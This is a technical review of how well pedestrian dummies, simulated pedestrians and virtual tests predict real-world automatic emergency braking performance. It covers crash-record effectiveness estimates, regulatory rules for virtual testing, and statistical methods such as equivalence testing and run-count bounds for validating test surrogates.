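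The cars' software was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the pedestrian, which had become better at staying out of their way. CARLA's controller also had no collisions with the human-like pedestrian, even though it does not actively yield to pedestrians. Testing with a realistic pedestrian can therefore give a fairer estimate of ordinary encounters but miss a weakness that would matter when someone fails to look. A test programme needs some pedestrians who make mistakes, and they need to make them at realistic rates if the tests are meant to estimate risk.

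The human-like model did produce some dangerous encounters. The team simulated 100 individual pedestrians and searched for the timing that brought each closest to the car. They measured closeness as the time between the pedestrian and the car passing the crossing point. For eight pedestrians, this gap was less than 1.5 seconds.

The team then used three sets of encounters, each separately, to adjust the distance at which CARLA's controller starts an emergency stop: the eight dangerous encounters, eight random ones, and encounters with an artificial jaywalker who may suddenly dash, freeze or turn back. It then tested each setting on the same 100 encounters with human-like pedestrians.

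| Controller setting | Average gap | Smallest gap | Runs with hard braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on dangerous human-like encounters | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on random human-like encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Tuned on the artificial jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on the jaywalker produced a car that braked too early and lost the most time, which shows how false alarms can affect a design. The apparent advantage of tuning on the eight dangerous encounters is less certain because the final test of 100 encounters included those eight, which were the hardest. Testing the controller on new individuals would be fairer.

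Wang and colleagues did not check any of these results with a real car. Their model also leaves out eye contact, groups and local customs. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of simulated pedestrian can change a car's test results and tuning, but not that the new results better match what happens on a street.

### Scenes generated by neural networks

Traditional simulators build a scene from shapes, surface textures and lights. Neural rendering instead reconstructs it from recordings of a real drive. One method, the neural radiance field, trains a network to give the colour and density of every point. Another, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft coloured blobs. Both can produce pictures from positions where the recording car never was.

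This gives testers realistic streets without modelling every building by hand, but the results are most reliable near the original route. Suppose the recording car drove past a parked van with a child standing behind it. If the simulated car takes a slightly different line, its camera should capture part of the child that may not appear in the recording. The method has to fill in that part, and an error there would affect the moment when the car should recognise a pedestrian.

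A learned world model goes further by generating what the sensors would record next, usually from what they have just recorded and what the car does. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, has announced one that generates data for several sensors together. In principle, such a model can invent a pedestrian and show how the encounter changes if the car brakes. The pedestrian must keep the same shape from frame to frame, react plausibly, and appear in the same place in the camera and lidar data.

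Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their review that a learned simulator that reproduces its recordings accurately may still be wrong once the car departs from the recorded path. A laboratory could check this by driving past the same dummy twice, once at constant speed and once braking. It would build the scene from the first drive, have the simulated car brake as in the second, and compare the generated data with the sensor recordings from the second drive.

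Developers must use separate recordings for this check and for training. If they trained both the world model and the car's software on the same footage, with few wheelchair users in it, the model might generate wheelchair users badly and the car might recognise them badly, without either error showing up in the test.

Of the 235 studies, 41 used generative methods to create or alter sensor data or scenes, including 14 with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and six with neural rendering. The team that ran the small-car experiment considers such methods promising for perception but warns of visual artefacts and invented details. More realistic images also do not correct a faulty model of the brakes.

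### When virtual results count

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must monitor vehicles after they enter service. UN News (2026) reports that the test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria.

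GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, identifies the new text as UN Regulation No. 185 and lists cars, buses and lorries among the vehicles it covers. The regulation applies to systems that do all the driving, so it does not set the conditions for simulating emergency braking in a car with a human driver.

A proposed companion text, a UN Global Technical Regulation listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests. An amendment proposed on 10 June 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Earlier UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the situations compared. For example, someone who validated a simulation with an adult crossing by day should explain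 why its results would hold for a child crossing at night.

The European Union can adopt such requirements through its own approval system. Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which governs the approval of new vehicles, incorporates UN regulations into EU rules (European Commission, 2025).

In the European ratings for driver assistance, Euro NCAP's *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) lets manufacturers submit simulated results, including for pedestrian crossings. Manufacturers must first qualify their simulation model against set acceptance criteria, and laboratories still carry out physical tests.

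The protocol allows for "perfect perception", in which the car's software receives every object within the sensors' idealised field of view already classified and with a 100 percent probability of existing. This is reasonable for checking how a car brakes across many speeds and impact points, but it doesn't test whether the car recognises a pedestrian. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' experiment with the small car, giving the planner the obstacles' true positions eliminated all four real failures. A virtual test with perfect perception can't reveal such failures.

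Recognition therefore has to be tested physically, which in the ratings means with a dummy. Even in a simulation that includes perception, the pedestrians may be modelled on dummies. IPG Automotive's *Virtual NCAP Homologation* advertises simulation software with a "4active NCAP Digital Twin Package", which suggests digital copies of 4activeSystems' test targets. A carmaker needs such copies to prepare for a rating, but to find out how the car would respond to people, it would need pedestrian models based on measurements of people, with their varied builds, clothes and movements.

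## Whether test results predict crashes on real roads

Engineers can check a simulated pedestrian against a dummy, and a dummy against a volunteer standing in front of a radar, but neither check involves a person stepping in front of a car in ordinary traffic. Crash records include such cases, so they provide an independent check on the whole process, from specifying the dummy to braking on real roads. If systems that stop for dummies also stop for people, cars with pedestrian braking should hit fewer pedestrians than similar cars without it.

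In the main studies, cars with automatic braking hit 8 to 30 percent fewer people than cars without it. There is very little evidence on whether cars that do well in tests with dummies hit fewer people than cars that do badly.

### Counting crashes that did not happen

A crash that a car avoids leaves no police report, so researchers compare cars that have a safety system with cars that lack it. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) studied car models on which pedestrian braking was optional. One of the study's two methods divided the number of pedestrian crashes by the number of years the cars were insured. According to IIHS (2022), Cicchino's employer, this method adjusted for the driver's age and gender, the state and the calendar year.

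Insured years don't show how far a car travelled, or on what roads. Researchers therefore often use induced exposure, which was Cicchino's other method. They count a type of crash that the system should not affect, usually one in which another vehicle runs into the back of the car, and treat it as a measure of time spent in traffic. If *A* is the number of cars that hit a pedestrian and *B* the number that another vehicle hit from behind, the relative risk is

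*R* = (*A*₁/*B*₁) / (*A*₀/*B*₀)

where 1 marks cars with the system and 0 marks cars without it. The estimated reduction is 1 − *R*.

*Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) applies this formula to Swedish accident records from 2012 to 2022. Cars with pedestrian braking hit 438 pedestrians, and other vehicles hit 1,361 such cars from behind. For cars without it, the numbers were 1,690 and 4,206. The ratios are 0.322 and 0.402, so *R* is 0.80 and the reduction is 19.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 10 to 30 percent.

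The main reason such a figure may be wrong is that cars with the system are also newer. The best data for studying this problem come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool vehicle and crash data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) warns that new cars with many assistance systems tend to have fewer crashes of every kind, which can make one system look more effective than it is. The analysis adjusts for drivers, places and model years, and makes an extra correction for cars from 2020 onwards because so few of them lack the system.

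These adjustments seem to matter a great deal. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a later analysis of much the same records, shows that about 25 percent of the cars in its pedestrian and cyclist crashes had pedestrian braking, compared with 32 percent of the cars hit from behind. Without adjustment, those shares imply a reduction of about 29 percent, whereas the adjusted estimate from 2025 was 8.5 percent. The two samples are not identical, but most of the apparent benefit evidently came from other differences between the cars, their drivers and the places they drove. The Swedish figure of 19.9 percent was not adjusted for these differences, so it may be too high.

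Estimates can also be wrong if pedestrian braking affects the control crash, being hit from behind. In an earlier Swedish study, *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems for pedestrians*, Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall (2023) saw no reason why it would. But a car that brakes suddenly gives the driver behind less time to react. If pedestrian braking made these hits 5 percent more common, correcting for this would lower the later Swedish estimate from 20 to 16 percent. To support using this control, PARTS cites comparisons with the distances cars actually travelled.

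Other biases make the systems look worse than they are. Crash records show whether a car was built with the system, but not whether the driver had switched it off. Some cars in the Swedish comparison group also had a simpler braking system that may sometimes detect pedestrians, although a rough check by Kullgren and colleagues found no sign that it reduced pedestrian crashes.

### How many pedestrian crashes braking prevents

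Insurers' records often don't state whether a crash involved a pedestrian. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, therefore used injury claims with no accompanying claim for damage to a vehicle or other property. HLDI's *Effect of Subaru EyeSight on pedestrian-related bodily injury liability claim frequencies* (2017) explains that many of these claims probably involve pedestrians or cyclists. Aylor's *The Pedestrian Problem* (2022) reports that such claims were 35 percent less frequent for cars with EyeSight, Subaru's camera-based system. This is the highest of the estimates, but it is based on a single make and an indirect measure of pedestrian crashes.

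Police records allow a more direct count.

| Study | Crashes with people on foot or bicycles | Estimated reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, US | Nearly 1,500 | 25–27%; injury crashes 29–30% | Excludes zero |
| Kullgren and colleagues, Sweden | 712 | 8% | −7 to 23% |
| Amin and colleagues, Sweden | 2,160 | 19.9% | 10 to 30% |
| PARTS, US | 17,220 | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% |

The two Swedish studies come from the same team and partly cover the same years, so they are not independent. IIHS summarises two American studies, one of General Motors vehicles and one of Toyota vehicles, which found reductions of 14 percent and 16 percent respectively. Neither result was statistically significant.

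The 34 percent figure in *Re-evaluating Automatic Emergency Braking*, an article from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), is Cicchino's result for roads with speed limits of 30 to 35 mph (48 to 56 km/h), not a separate finding.

The results of the two American police-record studies differ by more than chance would easily explain. Part of the reason may be that PARTS included cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom some early systems were not built to detect. PARTS also compared different models and model years, while Cicchino compared cars of the same model with and without the option. Comparing cars of the same model removes many differences between them, but people who pay extra for a safety system may drive more carefully.

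The correction for newer cars could also make the PARTS figure too low. If cars from 2020 onwards hit fewer pedestrians partly because their braking systems are better, subtracting a general model-year effect removes some of the real benefit. However, PARTS has by far the larger sample, and its members include carmakers, who have no incentive to underestimate the benefit. The studies do not establish the true reduction, but 10 to 20 percent is a reasonable guess.

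Pedestrian braking shows little sign of rapid improvement. In January 2025, MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reported a 9 percent reduction in crashes, the first statistically significant result for pedestrian braking from PARTS, which MITRE operates. The November estimate of 8.5 percent came from the same body of data. The estimate for fatal or serious injury crashes was 10.0 percent, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.8. Cars from model years 2020 to 2023 did somewhat better than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 2026 analysis looked at where equipped cars crash and did not re-estimate effectiveness.

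Braking for other cars works much better. In the same American records, it reduced crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49 percent. A car in the lane ahead is usually in view for many seconds, while a pedestrian may enter the car's path from the side at the last moment.

### Light, speed and turning

In the next table, the American figures for light cover injury crashes and come from CHOP. The Swedish figures come from Amin and colleagues.

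| Condition | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% | 20% (±12) |
| Darkness | 33% with street lighting (including dawn and dusk), no difference without | 17% (±18) |
| Lower speed limits | 32% up to 25 mph, 34% at 30–35 mph | 20% (±13) at 10–50 km/h |
| Higher speed limits | No difference at 50 mph or more | 20% (±29) at 60–120 km/h |
| Turning | No evidence of an effect | Not reported |
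| At intersections | Not reported | 34% (±16) |

The American result for unlit roads fits the track tests, in which many cars did much worse in the dark. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that 12 vehicles received a basic rating or no credit at night, although eight of them had earned one of the top two ratings in daylight.

Amin and colleagues suggest that better sensors may explain why they found a benefit in darkness when their earlier study had not. The difference could also be due to chance, because the earlier estimate for darkness was −8 percent with an interval from −45 to 29 percent, which includes the later figure of 17 percent. The Swedish category for darkness also combines lit and unlit streets, so it could show an overall benefit even if there was none on unlit streets.

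The newest American data raise some doubt about how large the night-time weakness still is. On unlit roads, PARTS found pedestrian braking on 22.4 percent of the cars that hit someone and 28.9 percent of the control cars. In daylight, the shares were 26.5 and 32.4 percent. By the formula for *R*, the unadjusted reduction is about 29 percent on unlit roads and 25 percent in daylight. Both figures are probably too high, for the same reasons as the overall unadjusted figure, but they do not suggest that the systems do worse in the dark. The evidence is limited, with only 804 crashes on unlit roads. PARTS calculated that it would need nearly 11,000 crashes, instead of 7,447, for the observed differences between light conditions to be statistically significant.

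The Swedish benefit at intersections is compatible with Cicchino's finding that the systems do not help when the car turns, because cars also drive straight through intersections. A car going straight can meet a pedestrian who crosses at a right angle, much as a dummy does. A turning car points its sensors away from the crosswalk until late in the turn.

Official track tests take place in dry weather, but in Sweden the reduction was larger in rain, fog or snow (34 percent, ±21) than in good visibility (17 percent, ±12). Kullgren and colleagues found a similar pattern and suggest that bad weather may impair drivers' ability to spot people more than it impairs cars' ability. The difference in each study is small enough to be due to chance.

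In the American data, PARTS also found that cars with pedestrian braking were overrepresented in crashes with 15- to 19-year-old pedestrians. They made up 29.3 percent of the cars that hit someone in that age group, compared with 24.0 percent for people aged 20 to 64. PARTS suggests that teenagers may take more risks and give the sensors less time. But the share was nearly as high for people over 65, at 28.8 percent, and risk-taking explains that less easily.

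Children aged 4 to 9, the group that includes the age of the standard child dummy, had the lowest share, 20.6 percent. This group had only 233 crashes, so the difference from the overall 25 percent could be due to chance. Cars near schools may also differ from cars elsewhere, and no control crash exists for pedestrian age. The low share is therefore weak evidence that carmakers have tuned their systems to a dummy of that size.

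### Do better-rated cars hit fewer people?

All of these studies compare cars with pedestrian braking to cars without it. To find out whether dummy test scores predict real crashes, researchers would have to compare equipped cars that scored high with equipped cars that scored low. No published study appears to do this for pedestrian braking.

One obstacle to checking whether test results predict crashes is a shortage of low-scoring cars. Aylor reports that in 2022, 54 percent of models had the top pedestrian rating from IIHS and another 30 percent had the second-best. Only 3 percent had a basic rating and 1 percent received no credit, while the rest did not offer the system. In 2019, 21 percent had the top rating and 44 percent did not offer the system.

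If top-rated cars hit 10 percent fewer pedestrians than basic-rated cars, researchers would need about 750 pedestrian crashes involving basic-rated cars to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If basic-rated cars were 3 percent of the vehicles on the road, researchers would have to record about 25,000 pedestrian crashes in total. The PARTS analysis had 17,220, including crashes with cyclists, and only 4,173 involved cars with the system. A larger difference would take fewer crashes to detect.

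Confidentiality is another obstacle. PARTS requires models from at least three manufacturers in each vehicle segment so that nobody can identify a company's results. PARTS could still group cars by their test scores and publish one crash rate for each group, if each group contained enough manufacturers.

Studies have linked test results to real crashes for older types of crash test. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, drivers of cars rated good in its original frontal test are 46 percent less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than drivers of cars rated poor. For a later frontal test, drivers of good-rated cars are 12 percent less likely to die in any frontal crash. Amin and colleagues cite similar evidence that pedestrians fare better when hit by cars with high Euro NCAP scores for pedestrian protection. Neither the frontal ratings nor these pedestrian scores depend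 on a perception system, so none of this evidence applies to pedestrian targets.

For vehicle targets, track and road results agree more closely. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) describes a study of more than 160,000 crashes and a five-car track experiment run with the Canadian transport ministry. On the road, warning and braking systems reduced crashes into the back of cars by 53 percent, of trucks by 38 percent and of motorcycles by 41 percent. On the track, the cars gave warnings in about nine out of ten runs toward the standard dummy car, but in fewer than eight out of ten toward several large vehicles and about seven out of ten toward two dummy motorcycles.

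In the track experiment, the five systems also warned of a real BMW X5, Ford F-250 and Nissan Altima at rates statistically equivalent to their rate for the dummy car. This is direct evidence that they responded to a soft target much as they would to a real vehicle, at least when issuing warnings. Researchers cannot run the same comparison for pedestrians, because it would require driving cars at real people.

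However, this agreement covers differences between types of target, not differences between cars. All five cars had the top rating in the original IIHS test, which used a dummy car, so that rating could not have predicted which of them would do worse with motorcycles. By the end of 2022, IIHS was giving every car it tested the top rating, and it discontinued the test.

For pedestrian crashes, the only hint that makes with better test results also do better on real roads comes from Subaru. Its EyeSight system had the largest reduction in the insurance data, and a Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in 52 of 53 runs in Kidd and Spivey's clothing experiment. But the insurance figure dates from several years before that Forester, and it cannot be compared directly with the police-record estimates. One make is also too few to show that test scores and crash rates are related.

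### Explaining the gap between track and road

In AAA's daylight tests with standard clothes, four cars avoided the dummy in 18 of 20 runs, or 90 percent. On American roads, pedestrian braking reduced daylight injury crashes by 32 percent, or by less if the lower PARTS estimate is more accurate. The AAA cars were newer, but the gap is still large. Amin and colleagues note that earlier research predicted reductions in pedestrian deaths of more than 80 percent, and they question whether current tests are valid for real situations.

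Braking systems in general prevent fewer crashes on real roads than predicted. *Evidence for the Crash Avoidance Effectiveness of Intelligent and Connected Vehicle Technologies*, a review that mostly covers rear-end crashes, reports crash reductions of 40 to 72 percent in simulations and 27 to 46 percent in crash data. It attributes the difference to how often drivers use the systems, how they drive and the state of the roads. A gap like this can therefore arise even when no pedestrian dummy is involved.

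Crash records include only encounters that ended in a crash. In many of them, a parked car hid the pedestrian, the pedestrian ran, or the driver was going too fast to stop in time. A standard crossing test has none of these difficulties. A system that handled every ordinary crossing might still prevent only a minority of crashes, because attentive drivers already handle most of those crossings.

At high speed, physics alone could explain the lack of benefit. To stop in time from 80 km/h (50 mph), even a car with ideal brakes has to start braking 1.1 seconds before it would hit the pedestrian. At that moment, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h towards the middle of the car's path is still about 70 centimetres outside it. Carmakers avoid making systems brake hard that early because of false alarms, so a system may fail to prevent the crash even if it recognises the pedestrian at once.

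The overall reduction in crashes isn't enough to tell whether a dummy represents people well. Let *s* be the share of crashes that a system could prevent if it recognised every pedestrian in time, and *r* the share of pedestrians in those crashes that it does recognise in time. The reduction in crashes is then *s* × *r*. A reduction of 20 percent could mean that *s* is 25 percent and *r* is 80 percent, in which case the car recognises most of these pedestrians, but crashes on real roads are harder to prevent than those staged on the track. It could also mean that *s* is 50 percent and *r* is 40 percent. If the car in this second case stopped for the dummy nine times out of ten, the dummy would be much easier to recognise than a person, even though the system would still save lives.

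Amin and colleagues found that serious injuries affected 12.3 percent of the pedestrians hit by cars with the system and 11.9 percent of those hit by cars without it. Injuries should have been less severe with the system if it had slowed cars that recognised a pedestrian too late to stop. The researchers suggest that the systems may have prevented a fifth of the crashes completely and had no effect on the rest.

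That reading is possible, but the data don't establish it. Only 138 of the pedestrians with hospital records were hit by equipped cars, so the result is compatible with the systems cutting the share of serious injuries by almost half. If the systems mainly prevent slower crashes, the remaining crashes will also be faster and more severe on average, which could hide a real reduction in impact speed.

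To separate *s* from *r*, researchers would need to know what the car detected before each crash. PARTS has no data on whether a system was on or whether it activated. Carmakers could supply the detection data for any cars that log when the software first classified an object as a pedestrian. If the software classified a pedestrian late despite good light and a clear view, that would suggest a recognition problem. If it classified the pedestrian early but the car still braked late, that would suggest the cause was the threshold the manufacturer had chosen.

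Comparisons with cars that lack automatic braking will become harder. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have met a pledge to put automatic braking on at least 95 percent of their cars, SUVs, pickups and vans. The pledge did not require pedestrian detection, but most current systems include it. Once nearly every new car has pedestrian detection, researchers will have to measure its benefit by comparing better systems with worse ones. The same comparison is needed to find out whether dummy scores predict crashes.

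## How to show that a surrogate is good enough

Crash records do not yet show whether cars that score well with dummies hit fewer people, so the case for a dummy has to rest on comparing it with people directly. The inference from "it brakes for the dummy" to "it brakes for people" has four steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The car stopped in its test runs, so it would nearly always stop for the dummy. This takes enough runs.
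2. The perception system produces the same outputs for a person as for the dummy. This takes a comparison with people.
3. The same outputs lead to the same result. This takes the same brakes, road surface and walking path in both cases.
4. People on real roads meet cars in situations like the staged one. This takes data on real encounters.

Even a perfect dummy cannot provide evidence for step 4. Steps 1 to 3 concern a person and a dummy in the same staged encounter, and simple mathematics connects them.

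### How far the two failure rates can differ

Suppose a laboratory logs the perception system's outputs for every frame of a run. These outputs vary from run to run, so they have one probability distribution for runs with the dummy and another for runs with people. The total variation distance *δ* between the two distributions is the largest difference in the probability of any single event, such as "the software first reports a pedestrian less than 10 metres away". It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common.

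Let *q*_dummy and *q*_person be the probabilities that the car fails to stop. If everything after the perception system is the same, then

|*q*_person − *q*_dummy| ≤ *δ*

To see why, take 1,000 typical runs with the dummy and 1,000 with people, and let *δ* be 0.10. An analyst could then pair 900 runs from each set so that both runs in a pair have identical outputs. Paired runs end the same way, at least on average. Suppose the car fails in 2 percent of the runs with the dummy, or 20 runs. In the worst case, all 20 are among the paired runs and the other 100 runs with people all end in a collision, so the car fails in 20 + 100 = 120 of the 1,000 runs with people, or 12 percent.

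A *δ* of 0.10 is a small difference by most standards. By a formula in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (2024), the best possible observer, shown the outputs of one run, would guess correctly whether they came from a person or a dummy with probability ½ + *δ*/2, or 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A difference this hard to detect in a single run can therefore allow the failure rate to be six times as high.

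The distance has to be measured over the whole run, because small differences in each frame add up. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) tracks how the overlap between two distributions shrinks with each step. If the two output distributions differ by 0.01 in each frame, their overlap after 40 frames (two seconds at 20 frames a second) could be as low as 0.99⁴⁰, or 67 percent, which makes *δ* 0.33.

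Researchers in this field commonly assume that everything downstream of detection is the same for a dummy as for a person. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) goes further and treats braking as fully determined once the perception system has detected an obstacle. This is reasonable for one car on one track, since the brakes work the same way whatever the obstacle is. The assumption fails if the person moves differently from the dummy, for instance by jumping back.

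The bound describes the worst case, so the true difference may be much smaller. An engineer can often get a tighter bound by comparing only the quantity that decides the outcome, such as the time to collision when the software first commands full braking. If the car fails whenever that time is below 0.57 seconds, the engineer needs to compare only how often it falls below that value with people and with dummies. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) uses a one-sided distance of this type, which counts only differences that make the real outcome worse than the simulated one.

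Buller, Lundin and colleagues, in *Evaluation of 3D Surrogate Vehicles for Automotive Safety Tests*, applied a similar measure to the radar echoes of a soft dummy car. They measured the dummy and four real cars on a turntable, then found the largest gap between the cumulative distributions for each pair of vehicles. At 28 GHz, viewed from behind, the dummy differed from the real cars by 0.15 to 0.24, while the real cars differed from each other by only 0.06 to 0.12. The dummy produced fewer weak echoes than the real cars, so a radar would miss it less often. These gaps are between signals, at a frequency that car radars don't use, so they are not values of *δ* for any braking system. But the same comparison is a useful way to judge a surrogate, because one that differs from real cars no more than they differ from each other is about as good as any single real car would be.

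### What has to match

If a dummy and a person produce the same distribution of signals at every sensor, the distribution of outputs must match too, because the same software processes both. Matching the raw signals is therefore sufficient for recognition equivalence, but not necessary, because the software discards most of what the sensors measure.

A dummy can closely match a person in physical units and still produce very different detection results. If a dummy's echo is always half a decibel weaker than a person's, and the software's detection threshold lies between the two, the software will always detect the person and never the dummy, so *δ* is 1.

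Looking realistic to people is neither sufficient nor necessary for a surrogate to be good enough. An unheated dummy may look realistic but lack the heat signature a thermal camera detects. An absurd-looking foam figure can still be a valid test target for a car that relies on radar alone.

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on artificial rain in perception tests, recommends checking both the rain itself and the perception system's outputs. Both checks are also worth making for dummies. Matching outputs are more direct evidence, but only for the system tested, while a good physical match is likely to help with other systems too.

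A dummy can be equivalent to a person for one perception system but not for another, so a carmaker that retrains its network or fits a new radar has to repeat the comparison. This is easier after a software update, because engineers can replay stored sensor recordings of people and dummies through the new version overnight. A new sensor requires new recordings.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

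Researchers who compare a surrogate with the real thing often find no statistically significant difference and treat this as evidence that the two are the same. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. A non-significant result can mean that no meaningful difference exists, or that the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect one.

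It is a mistake to accept a surrogate because its results don't differ significantly from real ones, since a smaller experiment makes a significant difference harder to detect. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compares 20 simulated and 20 real robot trials for each condition, and calls the results consistent if the 95 percent interval for the difference includes zero. If the trials were scored as pass or fail, 18 successes in simulation and 14 in reality would count as consistent, because the interval runs from about −4 to 44 percentage points. With the same success rates in 200 trials each, the interval would exclude zero and the simulation would fail the check.

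Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the surrogate differs from the real thing until the data show otherwise. The experimenter first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below its negative. At the 5 percent level, this is the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between these two limits. Drug regulators use the method for generic medicines, where the interval for the ratio between the two drugs has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

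The experimenter has to choose the margin based on the intended use and before seeing the data, since almost any result can pass with a margin chosen afterwards. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes 0.05 seconds too late to stop in time hits the pedestrian at 12 km/h, so a laboratory testing a dummy might require that average recognition times for people and dummies differ by less than 0.05 seconds. If recognition times have a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds and the true averages are equal, about 70 runs with people and 70 with dummies would give an 80 percent chance of demonstrating equivalence.

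Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give an invented example of testing a driving simulator. An automated car has 17 near misses in 500 encounters on the road (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The equivalence margin is 2 percentage points. The data do not establish equivalence, even though the observed difference of 1.15 points is within the margin and a conventional test would find no significant difference. The 90 percent interval for the difference, simulator minus road, runs from about −2.6 to 0.3 points, which extends beyond the margin. Zhao and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a slightly different calculation, which gives 83 percent confidence where they required 95.

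Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence only to 91 percent, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 real encounters. Extra runs with a surrogate can't make up for a shortage of real data. They also can't correct a systematic difference between the surrogate and what it represents. In the example, correcting that difference requires a better simulator. Zhao and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison after the car enters service, as more real data arrive.

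A surrogate can also pass because the test was too easy. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), which is about language models simulating people, considers a simulation that never responds to anything. If real people's average response is smaller than the margin, even this simulation passes. A car driving slowly on a bright day might likewise recognise a person, a good dummy and a cardboard cut-out equally early. A laboratory can guard against this by including a deliberately poor surrogate and checking that it fails.

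If safety is the only concern, it is enough to test whether people are harder to recognise than the dummy. Medical researchers call this kind of one-sided test a non-inferiority trial. A rating programme also has reason to test whether the dummy is harder to recognise than people, because such a dummy would lower the ratings of good cars and encourage carmakers to make their systems brake too readily.

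### How many runs it takes

If the true failure rate is *q* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with an unbroken series of successes, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

*q*_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five runs, this limit is 45 percent. The Toyota Camry in AAA's clothing tests avoided the dummy in all five night runs with standard clothes, but that result alone cannot rule out that the car fails almost half the time. Vincent and colleagues also show how to allow for a mismatch between test and reality. If the true failure rate can exceed the test rate by at most *δ*, the limit rises by *δ*.

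| Runs, all successful | Highest failure rate with the dummy | Highest failure rate with people, if *δ* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 36% |
| 20 | 14% | 24% |
| 59 | 5% | 15% |
| 299 | 1% | 11% |

More runs with the dummy never bring the limit for people below 10 percent, so at some point a better estimate of *δ* is more useful than another day of testing.

The formula assumes that each run is an independent random sample of the conditions of interest. Five runs with the same car, dummy and lighting are more alike than five encounters on a street, and if the software behaved identically every time, they would give no more information than one run. Similarly, a hundred approaches to one volunteer reveal little about anyone else. If a system has trouble with one person in 20, a group of 20 randomly chosen volunteers has a 36 percent chance of including no such person.

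Choosing the best of several results also weakens the evidence. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical robot controllers, one of which will look better than the rest by luck. A dummy maker might test ten designs against people and calculate an upper limit on each design's error with 95 percent confidence. If the maker keeps the design with the lowest limit, confidence in that limit can fall to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A fresh test of the chosen design avoids the problem.

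### Comparing dummies with people safely

Most of the comparison between a dummy and a real person can be done without putting anyone in front of a fast car. The car can respond differently to the two only if its perception system produces different outputs for them, so an experimenter can study recognition separately and test the brakes with a dummy.

| Method | How it works | What it leaves out |
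|---|---|---|
| Parked car | People and dummies cross in front of a stationary car | The car's own motion, which changes the camera picture and the radar signal |
| Slow approach | A driver approaches the figure slowly and stops well short | Recognition at high speed |
| Separated path | The car passes at normal speed while people and dummies take turns a few metres to the side | Figures directly in the car's path |
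| Replay | Engineers feed recordings of real people through the current software | Any response of the scene to braking |
| Mixed reality | A person in a safe area appears as a digital figure in the car's sensor data | The person's real appearance to the sensors |

Replaying a recording is more useful here than for testing a complete drive. The recording matches the encounter until the car begins to brake, and by then the software has either recognised the pedestrian or failed to. The engineer can note when the software first commands braking and calculate what happens next.

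The closest published example of a comparison in a moving car is *Objective Tests for Forward Looking Pedestrian Crash Avoidance/Mitigation Systems* (Carpenter, Moury and colleagues, 2014), which reports work for NHTSA by three carmakers and two suppliers. The team drove three cars towards a man of roughly median size and several mannequins, including a European shop-window figure. One car had a stereo camera, one a stereo camera and radar, and one a single camera and radar. Each approach began about 35 metres away at 10 mph (16 km/h), and the team repeated it five times per configuration. They varied the mannequins' arm position, leg spread and direction, and tried nine combinations of shirt and trousers.

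The team then chose the features that most consistently made the cars detect the dummy as they detected real people. The result was a foam man in a white shirt and dark trousers, with his feet about 50 centimetres apart and patches of radar-reflecting material on his thighs and torso. ISO later recommended a black shirt, which the team had not tried.

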